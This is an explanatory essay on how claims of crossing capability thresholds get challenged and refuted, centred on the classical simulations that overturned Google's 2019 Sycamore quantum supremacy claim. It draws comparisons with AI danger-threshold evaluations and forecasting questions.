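# How capability threshold claims get overturned, and what that means for AI forecasting

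## What a capability threshold claim says

A capability threshold claim is a statement that a machine has, or has not, passed a stated level of ability by a stated date. That level may be the best performance of any ordinary computer or of some group of people, or the point at which a system could help someone do serious harm. Companies announce that a threshold has been crossed, and forecasters estimate the probability of a crossing years in advance.

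In October 2019 Google announced that its Sycamore processor had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that Google estimated would take a leading supercomputer 10,000 years. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) lists this as the first experimental claim of quantum advantage (formerly called quantum supremacy), which means that a quantum computer does a defined task faster than any classical, or ordinary, computer can. Sycamore computes with 53 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. A qubit gives a 0 or a 1 when measured, but until then its state can be a weighted combination of both. A full description of 53 qubits takes 2<sup>53</sup> numbers, about nine million billion, which is why such a machine is hard to simulate on an ordinary computer.

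The other example is a claim that a machine has *not* crossed a capability threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI model released that September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of a danger level called CB-2. A model at that level could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons.

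### The parts of a claim

Both statements have the same six parts. One of them, the baseline, is whatever the claim compares the system with.

| Part | Google, 2019 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Sycamore, a 53-qubit processor | Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of the model with looser safeguards |
| Task | Draw strings of 0s and 1s from the output of a randomly chosen quantum circuit | Do the work of rare experts in developing a novel weapon |
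| Baseline | The best classical algorithm then known, on the Summit supercomputer | The experts |
| Measure | Running time, for samples of a given quality | An overall judgement across several tests |
| Evidence | A quality score estimated from easier circuits, and a calculated running time for Summit | Human-run evaluations and automated tests, one of them on designing RNA sequences |
| Date | October 2019 | September 2026 |

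A small change in one part of a claim can make it trivial. Google's task is random circuit sampling. The machines that perform it are noisy, so physicists ask how close the state inside the machine came to the ideal one. This closeness, called fidelity, is 1 for a perfect match, and Google put Sycamore's at about 0.002. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, asks what exactly a noisy machine should have to do. If the task is to produce strings that could have come from *some* state of at least a given fidelity, measured in the standard way, then coin flips pass for any required fidelity up to about 0.79. If the sampler must instead commit to one state that anyone could go on to measure in several different ways, coin flips no longer pass, and nobody knows an efficient classical method that would.

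Specialists also disagree about the evidence. The usual measure of sample quality is the cross-entropy score (XEB), which is 1 for ideal samples and 0 for uniformly random ones. Computing it for the hardest circuits requires the same calculation that is supposed to be infeasible, so experimenters estimate it from easier circuits and related quantities. Hangleiter calls the result "a proxy of a proxy" but accepts it because different ways of estimating the score agree and most of physics rests on this kind of evidence. Lanes, Beji and colleagues, who work at IBM and PASQAL, which build their own quantum computers, do not accept it. In *A framework for quantum advantage* (2025), they ask for an output whose correctness can be rigorously validated, and by that standard they call several sampling claims unsubstantiated.

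The measure behind an AI danger level is often vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model that Anthropic released in November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model belongs below CB-2, but asked what higher number would have put it above. Without an answer, outsiders can hardly check the verdict. Quantum computing has somewhat clearer measures, but Peter Love of Tufts University complained in *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025) that the field has no clear protocol for proposing, claiming and challenging an advantage.

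### Three logical forms

The claim that a system did X needs only one success. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. Later experiments can't undo that success, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that a single success may show that a task is feasible while giving little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. The claim that a system *can* do X also needs only one success. OpenAI made this kind of claim in its *Safety overview* (2026), when it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's Critical level of cyberattack ability.

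"No rival can do X" and "this model cannot do X" are much easier to overturn. Each implies that every possible attempt will fail, including attempts by methods nobody has thought of yet, so one later success disproves it. Google claimed that Sycamore had produced the samples and that no classical computer could keep up, and critics disputed the second claim. LaRose notes that many such experiments use tasks that nobody has rigorously proved to be hard, so the claim rests on the best classical algorithms known at publication.

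For an AI model, the unknown methods are mostly methods of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Because better elicitation may bring out more, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating danger test results as lower bounds. Developers sometimes word their claims accordingly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Ruling out a capability here means showing with enough confidence that a model is below the threshold, so failing to rule it out is a weaker claim than saying that the model has crossed the threshold.

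Whether the claim "this system is as good as people" is true depends on which people it is compared with, which tasks they do, how much time and help they get, and whether their average or their best result counts.

A hypothetical test shows how much these forms differ. A company builds 40 practice computer networks and lets its model try once to break into each. The model gets into 12, including network 7. A competitor's model, tried once on network 7, fails. Ten junior security staff, given a working day each, get into 12 of the 40 on average. The company also builds one hardened network, and its model fails all 100 attempts to break into it.

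Checking the logs is enough to settle the claim "The model broke into network 7." The claim "No other model can break into network 7" rests on one failed attempt by one rival, which is very weak evidence. The claim "The model is as good as security staff" has some support, but only for junior staff given one day. Even in that comparison, chance alone could have moved the model's score by five or six networks either way. Senior staff given a week might do far better.

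The remaining claim is "the model cannot break into the hardened network". If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 100 straight failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. This is about 5% for *p* = 3%, so the test makes rates above 3% implausible. But a model with a 1% success rate would still fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time, and an attacker who made another 100 attempts with it would have a 63% chance of getting in at least once. These results apply only to the prompts and tools that the company used.

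Kaur (2026) works out the general case in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If an unsafe model would cause a given harm often, a modest number of trials with no failures is strong evidence that a model is safe from that harm, stronger than a single reproduced failure is evidence that it is unsafe. The lowest harm rate for which this holds falls only as 1/*n* for *n* trials, so a harm a thousand times rarer requires roughly a thousand times as many trials. Kaur audited eight test suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

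### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is a wrong result, which can happen when a grader marks bad answers as good, an instrument drifts, or a person quietly does part of the machine's work. The claim about Sycamore did not fail this way. Hangleiter reports that researchers have since computed the score that Google could only estimate, and that it agrees with the estimate within the error bars.

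A claim can also rest on a correct result and a weak baseline. This is a risk whenever few people have tried other ways of doing the task. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) warns that on problems nobody has studied classically, the classical result to beat can change drastically from one day to the next, and it prefers problems on which classical methods have had years of practice. *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) describes one quantum result that several classical studies soon reproduced and then surpassed in accuracy. The quantum machine had performed as reported, but little effort had yet gone into solving the problem classically.

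In other cases, the number is right and the comparison is fair, but the measure does not track the ability. AI claims are especially prone to this problem because so many rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers run on one model after another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers often report the scores as if they were the ability itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes tests that cover too little of the ability from tests that respond to something irrelevant to it. Often nobody has checked for either problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition at all.

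Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. Kapoor and colleagues observe that any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, which inflates scores and weakens claims that a model has a capability. They also note that an agent that could do the job may fail because it ran into a CAPTCHA, which weakens claims that it lacks the capability. Anthropic met a version of this problem when it tested Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns. A variant of the model without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models score too near the top for it to separate them) and used simulated people as targets.

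Finally, people may give the words another meaning. LaRose uses "quantum advantage" for any task, useful or not, and notes that others reserve it for useful ones. Random circuit sampling has almost no use. A critic who says for that reason that Google never showed an advantage is applying a different threshold, which may well be more interesting, but has not found anything wrong with the experiment.

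### True on the day, or true for good

Hangleiter counts a result as a quantum advantage only if no classical machine can solve the task "at the time". The timing matters because "faster than any classical computer" can mean faster than any method known on the day of the announcement, faster than anything the computers of that day could have done with the right program, or faster than any classical computer ever will be. If somebody finds a better algorithm three years later that would have run on the old computers, the claim about known methods remains true, but the claim about what those computers could do was false from the start, though nobody could have known. If somebody instead builds a much faster classical computer, only the claim about all future computers could be overturned.

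Lanes and colleagues hold that a claimed quantum advantage must withstand the test of time, but that nobody should call it a failure if a classical method later overtakes it. This is a reasonable attitude to research, but it doesn't help settle a bet. A forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. People answer with probabilities, and the question is later resolved using written criteria. "Will a quantum computer outperform every classical computer on some task by the end of 2019?" could resolve one way if the criteria depend on what experts knew on December 31, 2019, and the other way if they depend on what later work revealed about that day.

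A claim that an AI model is below a capability threshold nearly always holds only for the time it was made, even if it gives no date. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the level below Critical. Its August 2026 announcement that it could not rule out Critical did not contradict those assessments, because they concerned other models. An assessment can also become outdated for a single model, because people can write better tools that make it more capable even if the model itself does not change.

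Readers can also mistakenly apply a claim, or its defeat, to a whole field when it concerns only one machine. When Hangleiter informally polled scientists working on quantum computing, fewer than half believed that anyone had achieved quantum advantage. Hangleiter thinks most had dismissed the idea after classical computers caught up with the 2019 Sycamore experiment, and had not followed the larger experiments that came later.

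### Grades of damage

LaRose sorts the damage to quantum claims into three grades based on classical simulation, which means reproducing a quantum computer's output on an ordinary computer. A *challenge* is work that makes the simulation significantly faster, though LaRose also uses the word for work that questions some aspect of the experiment. A *weak refutation* is evidence that classical computers could run the simulation in the reasonably near future. A *refutation* is a simulation that runs faster than the quantum computer did.

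The scale was made for claims that something cannot be done, and it applies most easily to "this model cannot do X". A challenge is a better prompt or tool that raises the model's score markedly but leaves it below the threshold. A weak refutation is evidence that the same model would pass the threshold with tools that developers can reasonably expect soon. The claim is refuted when someone gets the model to do X under the conditions that the claim covered. Those conditions matter as much as running time does in LaRose's definition. For example, a success that took a team of specialists and a year of computing does not refute a claim about what a novice could get out of the model in a week.

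When a claim says that a system equals a named group of people, doubts about how the testers recruited or instructed those people count as a challenge. Evidence that the group would win a fairer rematch is a weak refutation, and actually winning that rematch is a refutation. Weak refutation rarely applies to a claim that "this system did X", because the record of the success either holds up or does not. A change in the meaning of the words does not count against a claim. A claim is overturned once someone has refuted it or its makers have withdrawn it as stated, and it is disputed if it has met only challenges.

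## Google's 2019 quantum supremacy claim and its refutation

In less than five years, critics overturned Google's claim that no classical computer could keep up with Sycamore, moving through all three of LaRose's categories. They first challenged the claim with estimates, then weakly refuted it with a slow but complete simulation, and in 2024 refuted it with a simulation that ran faster than Sycamore had.

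The physicist John Preskill named the goal of quantum supremacy in a 2011 conference talk. Preskill (2012), in *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier*, used the term for controlled quantum systems performing "tasks surpassing what can be done in the classical world", which he hoped would happen soon. He added that nobody had proved, mathematically or experimentally, that classical computers cannot simulate quantum systems efficiently, so nobody could say for certain which tasks are out of classical reach. Google AI Quantum and collaborators (2019), in *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"*, addressed this with a practical rule that required a well-defined task, a programmable machine, and a problem that a supercomputer could not feasibly solve with "any known classical algorithm".

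### The experiment

A quantum circuit is a sequence of gates, which are operations on one or two qubits. Google's hardest circuits had 53 qubits and 20 cycles. In each cycle, every qubit went through a randomly chosen single-qubit gate, and then nearly every qubit went through a two-qubit gate with one of its neighbours. At the end, the machine measured all the qubits and returned a string of 53 zeros and ones. Interference makes some strings much more likely than others, and the task is to draw strings with the right probabilities. Google's Sycamore processor drew a million strings in 200 seconds. In *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, Martinis and Boixo (2019) estimated that the same task would take the world's fastest supercomputer 10,000 years.

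Sycamore's output was mostly noise, and a classical computer had to match only that noisy output. LaRose quotes error rates of 0.16% for single-qubit gates and 0.62% for two-qubit gates. These rates are very low, but the circuit contained 1,113 single-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates, so the chance that no gate failed was only about 1.2%. Errors in preparing and reading the qubits lowered it further. Google's final estimate of the fidelity, averaged over ten circuits, was 0.224% ± 0.021 percentage points, which means that roughly one string in 450 came from a run without errors and the others were close to random.

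### How the score works

Google judged its strings with the cross-entropy score:

*F* = 2<sup>*n*</sup> E[*p*(*z*)] − 1

Here *n* is the number of qubits, *p*(*z*) is the probability that a perfect machine would return the string *z*, and E is the average over the strings that the real machine returned. A machine scores well if it tends to return strings for which *p*(*z*) is high.

Suppose a two-qubit circuit gives its four possible strings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

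| How the strings are chosen | Average of *p*(*z*) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sampling | 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365 | 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.25 | 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0 |
| Always the likeliest string | 0.5 | 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.0 |

In a large random circuit, sampling from the circuit's ideal output distribution scores 1 instead of 0.46, because the probabilities follow a known pattern in which a string sampled this way is on average twice as likely as one picked uniformly at random. If a machine samples from the ideal distribution some of the time and picks strings uniformly at random otherwise, its score equals the fraction of samples that come from the ideal distribution. Google could therefore use the score to estimate fidelity.

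The last row of the table shows a weakness in the score. A cheat who always returns the most likely string beats an honest sampler, and in a large circuit would score far above 1. Anyone who looked at the strings could spot this particular cheat, but no one could from the score alone. In practice, cheating is hard because finding the likely strings takes a lot of computing, and researchers went on to study how much.

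A million strings give the score a standard error of about 0.001, nearly half the value Google was trying to measure. Google therefore drew three million strings from each of ten circuits, which reduced the standard error to about 0.00018.

### A score nobody could compute

The score depends on *p*(*z*), which classical computers supposedly couldn't calculate for the hardest circuits. Google computed the score directly for circuits of up to 43 qubits, and for 53-qubit circuits with an easier arrangement of gates and only 14 cycles. It had to extrapolate the score for harder circuits.

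Google used two kinds of simplified circuit to estimate scores it couldn't compute directly. In a *patch circuit*, it removed all the two-qubit gates along a line dividing the chip, so that a classical computer could handle each half separately and multiply the two scores. In an *elided circuit*, it removed only some of those gates, in the early cycles, which left the halves connected but kept the calculation feasible. Where Google could also compute the full circuit's score, the elided circuit's score matched it closely, with an average ratio of 1.01 and a spread of 5%. Google then ran elided versions of the hardest circuits and took their score as the score of the full circuits. Multiplying the error rates of all the individual parts gave a similar answer, within 10% to 20%.

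Pan and Zhang (2021), in *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits*, pointed out that nobody had verified the samples from the circuits behind Google's supremacy claim. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) notes that the scores for patch circuits and full circuits seem too close. Patch circuits contain fewer gates, so they should have scored about 10% higher, but the scores agreed over hundreds of circuits. Google had also noticed this and attributed it to having tuned its gates for full circuits.

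A more basic limitation of patch circuits is that they can't reveal errors in the connections the experimenters removed. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) describes a check that avoids this limitation and needs no classical simulation. The machine runs a circuit forwards and then exactly backwards, and the experimenters count how often it returns to its starting string. Doubts about Sycamore's extrapolated score were reasonable in 2019, but as Hangleiter reports, the score that researchers later computed in full agreed with Google's estimate.

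### Where the 10,000 years came from

The classical running time, the other half of the claim, was also an extrapolation. Google's best simulator also cut the chip in two. A two-qubit gate across the cut can be written as a sum of up to four simpler terms that treat the halves separately. With 35 gates across the cut, there were 4<sup>31</sup> × 2<sup>4</sup> combinations of terms to simulate and add up. Google grouped them into 4<sup>30</sup> jobs (about a billion billion), timed the first thousand, and multiplied their average time of 246 seconds by the number of jobs.

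Google's estimate counted only 0.2% of the simulation's jobs, because running a fraction of them gives a fidelity of about that fraction, and Sycamore's own fidelity was 0.2%. Those jobs would take 160 trillion core-hours and cost 3.1 trillion dollars at Google's cloud prices. On a million processor cores, they would run for about 18,000 years. Google's table of approximate running times gives 10,000 years, but the difference hardly matters for an estimate of this kind.

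Later accounts usually say the 10,000-year estimate was for Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, although Google's calculation assumed a million generic cores. The wording also changed before publication. A draft of *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor* stated that a supercomputer "would require approximately 10,000 years", while the published version (2019) stated that "our benchmarks currently indicate" this figure. The published wording limits the claim to the programs Google had tried, which makes it much easier to defend, but most people remembered the draft's claim about supercomputers in general.

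### IBM's two and a half days

The first rebuttal appeared on October 21, 2019, two days before the official announcement, because a copy of Google's paper had leaked in September. In *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019) at IBM proposed the most direct method, which is to store an amplitude for each of the 2<sup>53</sup> possible strings and update them all gate by gate. An amplitude is a number whose squared size is the string's probability. Google had dismissed this method because no supercomputer had enough working memory for much more than 49 qubits. The IBM team noticed that the Summit supercomputer also had 250 pebibytes of disk space, and that the amplitudes would take up only 64. They estimated a running time of 2.55 days, about three quarters of it spent moving data to and from the disks.

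IBM's proposed simulation would have produced a much better result than Sycamore's, giving every amplitude with high fidelity, but IBM never ran it. Pednault and colleagues wrote that they "did not carry out these computations", and based their estimate on published performance figures and internal benchmarks. LaRose therefore calls the challenge unsubstantiated.

IBM's method was also close to its limit. Each added qubit doubles the storage needed, so 54 qubits would take 128 pebibytes and 55 would take 256, slightly more than Summit had. If IBM was right, Google's figure was already too high by a factor of about 1.4 million when it was published, but Sycamore was still about 1,100 times faster than Summit would have been. *Superconducting Qubits* (2019), a review of the technology, puts Sycamore's lead at three to nine orders of magnitude, depending on the classical method assumed.

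### Tensor networks

The rebuttals that eventually succeeded never stored all the amplitudes. They used tensor networks, which are easiest to follow in a very small case.

In a simple example, one qubit starts at 0 and passes through the same gate twice. A table of four numbers, called a *tensor*, describes the gate, with one number for each pair of input and output. Here the numbers are 0.707 for 0→0, 0→1 and 1→0, and −0.707 for 1→1. The qubit's value between the gates, which can be 0 or 1, is an *edge* that joins the two tables. Multiplying the entries along each of the two routes and adding the products gives the amplitude for ending at 0, which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For ending at 1, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the qubit always ends at 0. Summing over an edge and replacing the two tables with one is called *contraction*.

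Sycamore's circuit works the same way on a larger scale. A two-qubit gate is a table of 16 numbers with four edges, and after some simplification the whole circuit becomes a network of 455 tensors. A computer fixes the start of the network to zeros and the end to the strings whose amplitudes are needed, then merges tensors until only those amplitudes are left.

The merging order doesn't affect the answer, but it greatly changes the amount of work, because a half-finished table with *k* loose edges contains 2<sup>*k*</sup> numbers. Order also matters when multiplying ordinary matrices. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by two 1,000-by-1,000 tables, one after the other, takes two million multiplications, while multiplying the tables together first takes a billion.

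Even with a good contraction order, the largest table may not fit in memory. *Slicing* avoids this by splitting the calculation into smaller jobs. The computer sets one edge to 0 and contracts the rest, does the same with the edge set to 1, and adds the two results. In the small example, the 0 slice contributes 0.5 to each ending, and the 1 slice contributes 0.5 to one and −0.5 to the other. Each sliced edge makes the tables smaller and doubles the number of jobs. The total work usually increases, but the jobs are independent, so thousands of processors can share them.

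If the computer calculates only the 0 slice and discards the other, both endings in the small example have amplitude 0.5, so the qubit seems equally likely to end at 0 or at 1. Its fidelity to the correct answer is one half. In a large random circuit, each edge cut this way also halves the fidelity and at least halves the work. That loss would be unacceptable in an exact calculation, but a rival to Sycamore only has to match a fidelity of 0.2%. It can cut eight edges and still have a fidelity of (1/2)<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.39%. A ninth cut would reduce this to just under 0.2%, slightly worse than Sycamore.

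### From 195 days to 86 seconds

LaRose recounts the first tensor-network estimates, which came in 2020. In February, one group found much better contraction orders and estimated that the task would take 195 days on Summit. That same month, another group simulated a 54-qubit circuit of the same depth on a single processor core in less than 48 hours, but with a two-qubit gate that is easier to simulate than Google's. With a gate like Google's, the group could not reach Sycamore's fidelity. In May, a third group estimated that the task would take 12 hours on Summit. This estimate assumed that Summit would run at its full theoretical speed, but the group's program had reached only about 15% of that speed on shallower circuits. At 15%, the task would take more than three days.

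In March 2021 Pan and Zhang went beyond estimates and produced strings from the full 20-cycle circuit. Using 60 GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel) for five days, they obtained a million strings with a score of 0.739, more than 300 times Sycamore's. But the strings were not independent. One contraction yielded about two million strings that all agreed in 32 of their 53 bits, and Pan and Zhang selected the best million. Sycamore's strings have no such pattern, and Pan and Zhang would have had to repeat the contraction thousands of times to remove it from theirs.

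The next attempt came in October 2021, when a Chinese team reported a run of 304 seconds on the Sunway supercomputer. LaRose gives this as the time to produce a single string, but Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, give it as the time to produce a million correlated strings. In either case, the team did not perform the same task as Sycamore.

Pan, Chen and Zhang carried out Sycamore's sampling task on classical hardware in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, posted on November 4, 2021, two years and twelve days after Google's announcement. They cut eight edges of the tensor network representing the circuit, at four of the two-qubit gates, and made some smaller approximations. The estimated fidelity was 0.0037, well above Sycamore's. They then computed amplitudes for about a million unrelated groups of 64 strings in one contraction,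 and drew one string from each group so that the samples were independent. The run took about 15 hours on 512 GPUs.

Pan and colleagues chose where to cut the network so that the rest became much easier to contract, which saved far more work than the lost fidelity would suggest. Low fidelity alone does not explain their success, because Google's estimate of 10,000 years already included a discount for it.

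Fifteen hours is still 270 times as long as Sycamore took, but Pan and colleagues estimated that the run would take a few dozen seconds on one of the largest supercomputers if it worked efficiently. LaRose counts this as a weak refutation.

In June 2024, Zhao and colleagues refuted the claim by using 1,432 GPUs to produce three million independent strings with a score of 0.002 in 86.4 seconds. Sycamore needed 600 seconds for three million, so they describe their run as seven times faster. LaRose compares the 86.4 seconds with Sycamore's 200 seconds for one million strings, which understates the gap. The GPU run used 13.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and Sycamore used 4.3. Much of the improvement came from linking GPUs in groups of eight that shared 640 gigabytes of memory. This made more room for large tables, so the program needed far fewer slices.

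| First posted | Who | Time | Compared with Sycamore | Run or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Google | 10,000 years | 1.6 billion times as long | Estimate |
| October 2019 | Pednault and colleagues | 2.55 days | 1,100 times | Estimate |
| February 2020 | A group cited by LaRose | 195 days | 84,000 times | Estimate |
| May 2020 | A group cited by LaRose | 12 hours | 216 times | Estimate |
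| March 2021 | Pan and Zhang | 5 days | 2,160 times | Run, correlated strings |
| November 2021 | Pan and colleagues | 15 hours | 270 times | Run |
| June 2024 | Zhao and colleagues | 86.4 seconds | One seventh | Run |

The simulation times do not fall steadily, because it is easier to get a short time by estimating for an ideal machine than by running the simulation. Someone following only the estimates would have thought in May 2020 that the contest was nearly over, four years before it was. Google published its exact circuits and the strings it had sampled, which LaRose says sped up the rebuttals considerably. If Google had kept them secret, its claim might still look unrefuted.

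### Gaming the score

The tensor-network programs roughly simulated the circuit, but a separate attack in 2021 targeted only the score. It split the 53-qubit circuit into two halves, ignored the gates between them, and simulated each half exactly, which is easy for 26 or 27 qubits. Google had made the same cut in its patch circuits. Strings that are likely in the halves tend to be slightly likelier than average in the whole circuit, so they earn a positive score. LaRose reports that the attack took about a second on one GPU and scored 0.00027, or 12.3% of Google's score. Zhao and colleagues report 0.6 seconds and a score of 0.000185, or about 8% of Google's.

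This did not refute the claim, because the attack scored only about a quarter of the 0.001 fidelity that Google had set in advance as its threshold. But it took one second and simulated none of the interaction between the halves. A score above zero is therefore weak evidence of a quantum computation, and a score of 0.002 is good evidence only as long as nobody finds an attack several times better. The attack's inventors also found that, as circuits grow, its score falls more slowly than that of a quantum machine with a fixed error rate. Later work found limits to the method, for example on circuits in which every qubit can interact with every other.

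The 2024 refutation used the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues computed approximate probabilities for 1,024 times as many strings as they needed and kept the most likely ones. In theory, this raises the score by a factor of ln 1,024, or about 7, without making the simulation more faithful, so they needed to compute only 0.03% of the slices. The score was supposed to measure fidelity, but they matched Google's score with a simulation whose fidelity, when checked against exact results, was about 0.018%, roughly a twelfth of Sycamore's.

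Whether this undermines the refutation depends on what the task was. If it was to produce independent strings with a score of 0.002, Zhao and colleagues did it faster than Sycamore. If it was to sample from a state with a fidelity of 0.2%, they would have needed 7 to 12 times as much work, which would take 10 to 18 minutes on the same GPUs, no better than Sycamore's 10 minutes. But their running time fell in proportion to the number of GPUs, so a cluster twice the size should beat Sycamore even on the stricter standard. LaRose also mentions an unpublished 50-fold improvement by the same group. It seems fair to call the claim refuted, though by a smaller margin than the published run suggests.

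### What fell and what did not

Pan and colleagues overturned Google's 10,000-year estimate by completing the task in 15 hours, nearly six million times faster. IBM may have been right that the estimate was already wrong in 2019. Google had carefully estimated how long its own best program would take. As Pan and colleagues observe, this was not a minimum time for all possible programs, and nobody knew how to calculate one.

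When Google made its claim in October 2019, nobody could have done the task classically in Sycamore's 200 seconds. Even IBM's untested plan would have taken more than two days. Google's claim therefore remains true by the standard of *A Review and Collection of Metrics and Benchmarks for Quantum Computers* (2025), which compares a quantum computer with the best classical methods and hardware of its time.

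It is harder to say whether the computers of 2019 could have won with the right program. Summit had 27,648 GPUs of the generation that Pan and colleagues used. If their 15-hour job had spread evenly over all of them, it would have taken about 17 minutes, five times as long as Sycamore. So even with a program written two years later, Summit would probably have lost, though by a factor of five rather than a billion. Zhao and colleagues' program does far less arithmetic but relies on more memory than Summit's GPUs had, so its speed on Summit is hard to guess.

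Google's researchers wrote in 2019 that classical algorithms and computers would improve, and called the computation needed for classical simulation "a moving target". They also pointed out a 16-fold speed-up that they had not yet programmed. But they seem to have expected slower progress. They wrote of problems becoming tractable in ten years, while Pan and Zhang took only 17 months to cut the classical running time from Google's estimate of 10,000 years to five days. Google's researchers also expected classical improvements to matter little, because each added qubit increases the work far more for a classical computer than for a quantum one. By the time Zhao and colleagues outperformed the 53-qubit experiment, Google had moved on to circuits of 67 and 70 qubits.

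## How later quantum advantage claims have fared

LaRose's December 2024 review has a table of eleven quantum advantage claims, starting with Google's from 2019. LaRose classified two as refuted by critics, four as weakly refuted, two as challenged and three as unrefuted. A revised version of the review has the same totals.

| Status | Claims | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Google 2019 (53 qubits); IBM 2023 (127 qubits) | 2 |
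| Weakly refuted | Three photonic experiments at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and one at the company Xanadu | 4 |
| Challenged | Two random circuit sampling experiments at USTC in 2021 (56 and 60 qubits) | 2 |
| Unrefuted | Two Google experiments of 2023 (67 and 70 qubits); D-Wave 2024 | 3 |

A single paper in June 2023 accounts for all four weak refutations, so the eleven cases were not all separate contests. The photonic experiments sent specially prepared light through a network of beam splitters and counted photons at the outputs. The experimenters estimated that classical computers would need up to billions of years to do the same. But noise in real equipment makes part of the output behave like ordinary thermal light, which is easy to simulate. By handling that part separately, the 2023 program drew ten million samples in about an hour. The experiments had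 taken minutes, so LaRose does not count this as a full refutation. The oldest of the four claims had lasted thirty months and the newest six weeks.

### Simulated magnets: IBM and D-Wave

IBM and D-Wave used their machines to simulate physics. In June 2023 IBM researchers modelled a magnet on a 127-qubit processor, with each qubit representing a tiny magnet that interacts with its neighbours and an outside field. They measured its average properties after up to 60 layers of gates, and argued that the experiment was too large to simulate with the two kinds of tensor network they had considered.

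Twelve days after IBM published its results, another group reproduced them in a few minutes on a laptop. Two days after that, a different group argued that the hardest quantity IBM measured depended in effect on about 100 of the circuit's 2,880 two-qubit gates, and matched the data by simulating only 30 qubits. By August the simulation took three seconds on a single processor. In September a program that ran in seconds also handled versions of the experiment with 433 and 1,121 qubits, so a larger machine of the same kind would not have made the claim hold.

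The laptop calculation used belief propagation. This method gives each qubit a small table of numbers linked to its neighbours' tables, and estimates what the rest of the network contributes to each table. It passes these estimates between neighbours until they stop changing. *Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result is exact if the links form a tree, with no closed loops. IBM's qubits sit on a sparse lattice of large hexagons, which is close enough to a tree for the method to work well.

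D-Wave's machines let the qubits evolve continuously instead of applying gates one by one. In March 2025 the company published a study in *Science* of magnets arranged in square, cubic, diamond, and densely linked "biclique" layouts. According to Quantum Computing Report, a trade publication, D-Wave estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would take nearly a million years to match its largest results. The estimate assumed Frontier would use matrix product states, a kind of tensor network that arranges its tables in a line and therefore suits chains of qubits much better than dense three-dimensional lattices.

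Critics posted preprints that month, and in May 2026 *Science* published a rebuttal by researchers at Boston University and the Flatiron Institute in New York. The Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions* describes how they simulated square, cubic and diamond lattices with belief propagation, doing many of the first calculations on a laptop. Their results agreed with theory, tests on smaller problems, and D-Wave's data.

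D-Wave replied that the rebuttal had left out most of what made the experiment hard. The Flatiron team had not attempted the biclique layout or the largest three-dimensional lattices, computed some of the more complicated quantities measured in the experiment, or addressed the most strongly coupled magnets. D-Wave also cited a study in which belief propagation failed to converge on such magnets. That study judged correctness against D-Wave's own processor, so it is weak evidence for anyone who doubts the processor.

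Both sides can be right, because D-Wave made a single claim about a set of problems. The simulations show that several of these problems can be solved without a quantum computer, but not that a classical computer can solve all of them, so the foundation's headline overstates the result. On LaRose's scale, the simulations count as a challenge, and D-Wave's claim is disputed.

### Peaked circuits

A peaked circuit is designed to return one particular string far more often than any other. Whoever builds the circuit knows the string, so they can check a machine's answer by comparing the two. This avoids the verification problem of random circuit sampling.

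*Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues, October 2025) describes peaked circuits that the startup BlueQubit designed and ran on a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine. The team first trained a short circuit to give one string a probability of about 10%. They lengthened it by inserting a block of gates followed by the same block in reverse, which together do nothing. The two halves would have been easy to spot and delete, so the team disguised them by relabelling qubits, altering angles and replacing groups of gates with near-equivalents. On a circuit with 1,917 two-qubit gates, the machine returned the right string 17 times in 2,000 runs. That is far below 10%, but by chance the string would almost never appear even twice.

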